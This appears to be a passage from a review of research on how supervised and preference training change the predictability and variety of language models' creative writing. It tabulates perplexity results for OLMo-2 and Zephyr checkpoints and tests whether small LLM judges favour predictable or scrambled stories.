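All these comparisons treat post-training as one step, although it usually combines supervised examples, preference training and other reinforcement learning. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) separated the stages by using versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, that the developers had released at different points in training. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. All versions received the prompts in the same plain format, which avoids the problem of prompting base and post-trained models differently.

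The researchers measured surprise, the logarithm of perplexity, in two ways. First, they used the other family's base model, which had no part in writing the stories. Second, they subtracted the surprise of the family's own base model from that of its final model. A negative result means that the final model assigns a story a higher probability than the base model does.

| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2, surprise to the outside model | OLMo-2, final minus base | Zephyr, surprise to the outside model | Zephyr, final minus base |
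|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.92 | +0.43 | 2.11 | +0.24 |
| Supervised | 1.74 | −0.12 | 1.58 | −0.14 |
| Preference | 1.78 | −0.57 | 1.60 | −0.33 |
| Final | 1.77 | −0.58 | same as preference | same as preference |

The stories' perplexity under the outside model fell only during the supervised stage, from about 8.2 to 4.9 for Zephyr. Preference training then made the stories very slightly less predictable.

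The second measure kept falling during preference training, which suggests that this stage adds a style particular to the family. This evidence is weaker because models easily predict their own writing. Zephyr's preference-trained copy is its final model, so it is scoring its own stories. OLMo-2's preference-trained copy and final model are separate, but their stories are almost indistinguishable by this measure, so the preference-trained copy is nearly scoring its own work too.

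The study also has no human stories, so although it shows that supervised training made the writing more predictable, it doesn't show whether that moved the writing away from what people would write. Greater predictability is compatible with the lower overlap with human text that Anand and colleagues found, because text in which each word is likely may still contain long sequences that nobody has written.

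The stage at which models lose variety differs from model to model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lineages, Think and Instruct, through the same three kinds of training. Think lost most of its variety during supervised training, and Instruct during preference training. Part of the reason is that a stage can only remove variety that earlier stages have left. A third version, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept nearly all of its variety in stories. Its rewards had nothing to do with creative writing, so they didn't push it to write stories in one particular way.

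Anand and colleagues traced part of the AI-like style to a direction in the models' internal activity. This part was generally strongest after supervised training in Tülu 3, but not in OLMo 3. Preference data is a likely source of some habits. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced the recurring names, settings and professions in machine stories to preference data, not to the original training text. But Zamaraeva and colleagues found that preference training had no consistent effect on Tülu 3's use of "rather than".

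The evidence that post-training as a whole makes a model's writing less human is therefore much stronger than the evidence that preference training does. In studies with different weaknesses, several open models moved away from human English in their grammar and vocabulary after post-training, and their text became easier to detect. Preference training can amplify a small preference among raters, as its objective shows, and it seems to have narrowed the writing of some models. But no study described here shows that it is the main reason assistants sound like machines. In the two model families that Nik Khah and Bahreini followed, supervised training changed the predictability of the writing more than preference training did.

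### Whether the judge's taste changes too

If post-training also made models prefer predictable writing, an LLM judge would reward the change it is supposed to detect. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by having each family's models, from every stage of training, judge 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. When asked which story was better, no post-trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point. However, the data don't rule out an increase of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in predictability.

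This is reassuring, but it covers only two small models and ten prompts. The stories in each pair also came from different training stages, so a preference for predictable writing is hard to separate from a preference for stories from a particular stage. The researchers tried to make pairs that differed only in predictability, but some of the less predictable stories stopped making sense.

A bigger problem appeared in a basic check, where the judges compared intact stories with copies whose words were in random order. Every judge passed when asked which was "better", but all the trained judges failed when asked which was "more creative". Zephyr's supervised copy chose the scrambled version 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as "unusual". Before using a small model to judge creative writing, it is worth running this check with the exact question the model will be asked.

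### Isolating preference training

A more informative test would use copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. The researcher would give each copy the same human-written openings as plain text and compare its continuations with the human ones, using the same features and sampling settings throughout. Reporting the results with and without broken texts would show how much the filter affects them. Readers should also judge some of the texts, because none of these studies asked readers whether a person or a machine had written the base and post-trained versions.

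This would show at which stage the writing changed, but not whether the raters' taste caused the change. To test that, a developer could train two identical copies of a supervised model on the same pairs of responses, one using the raters' real choices and the other using winners picked at random. If only the first copy moved away from human writing, the raters' choices would be responsible.
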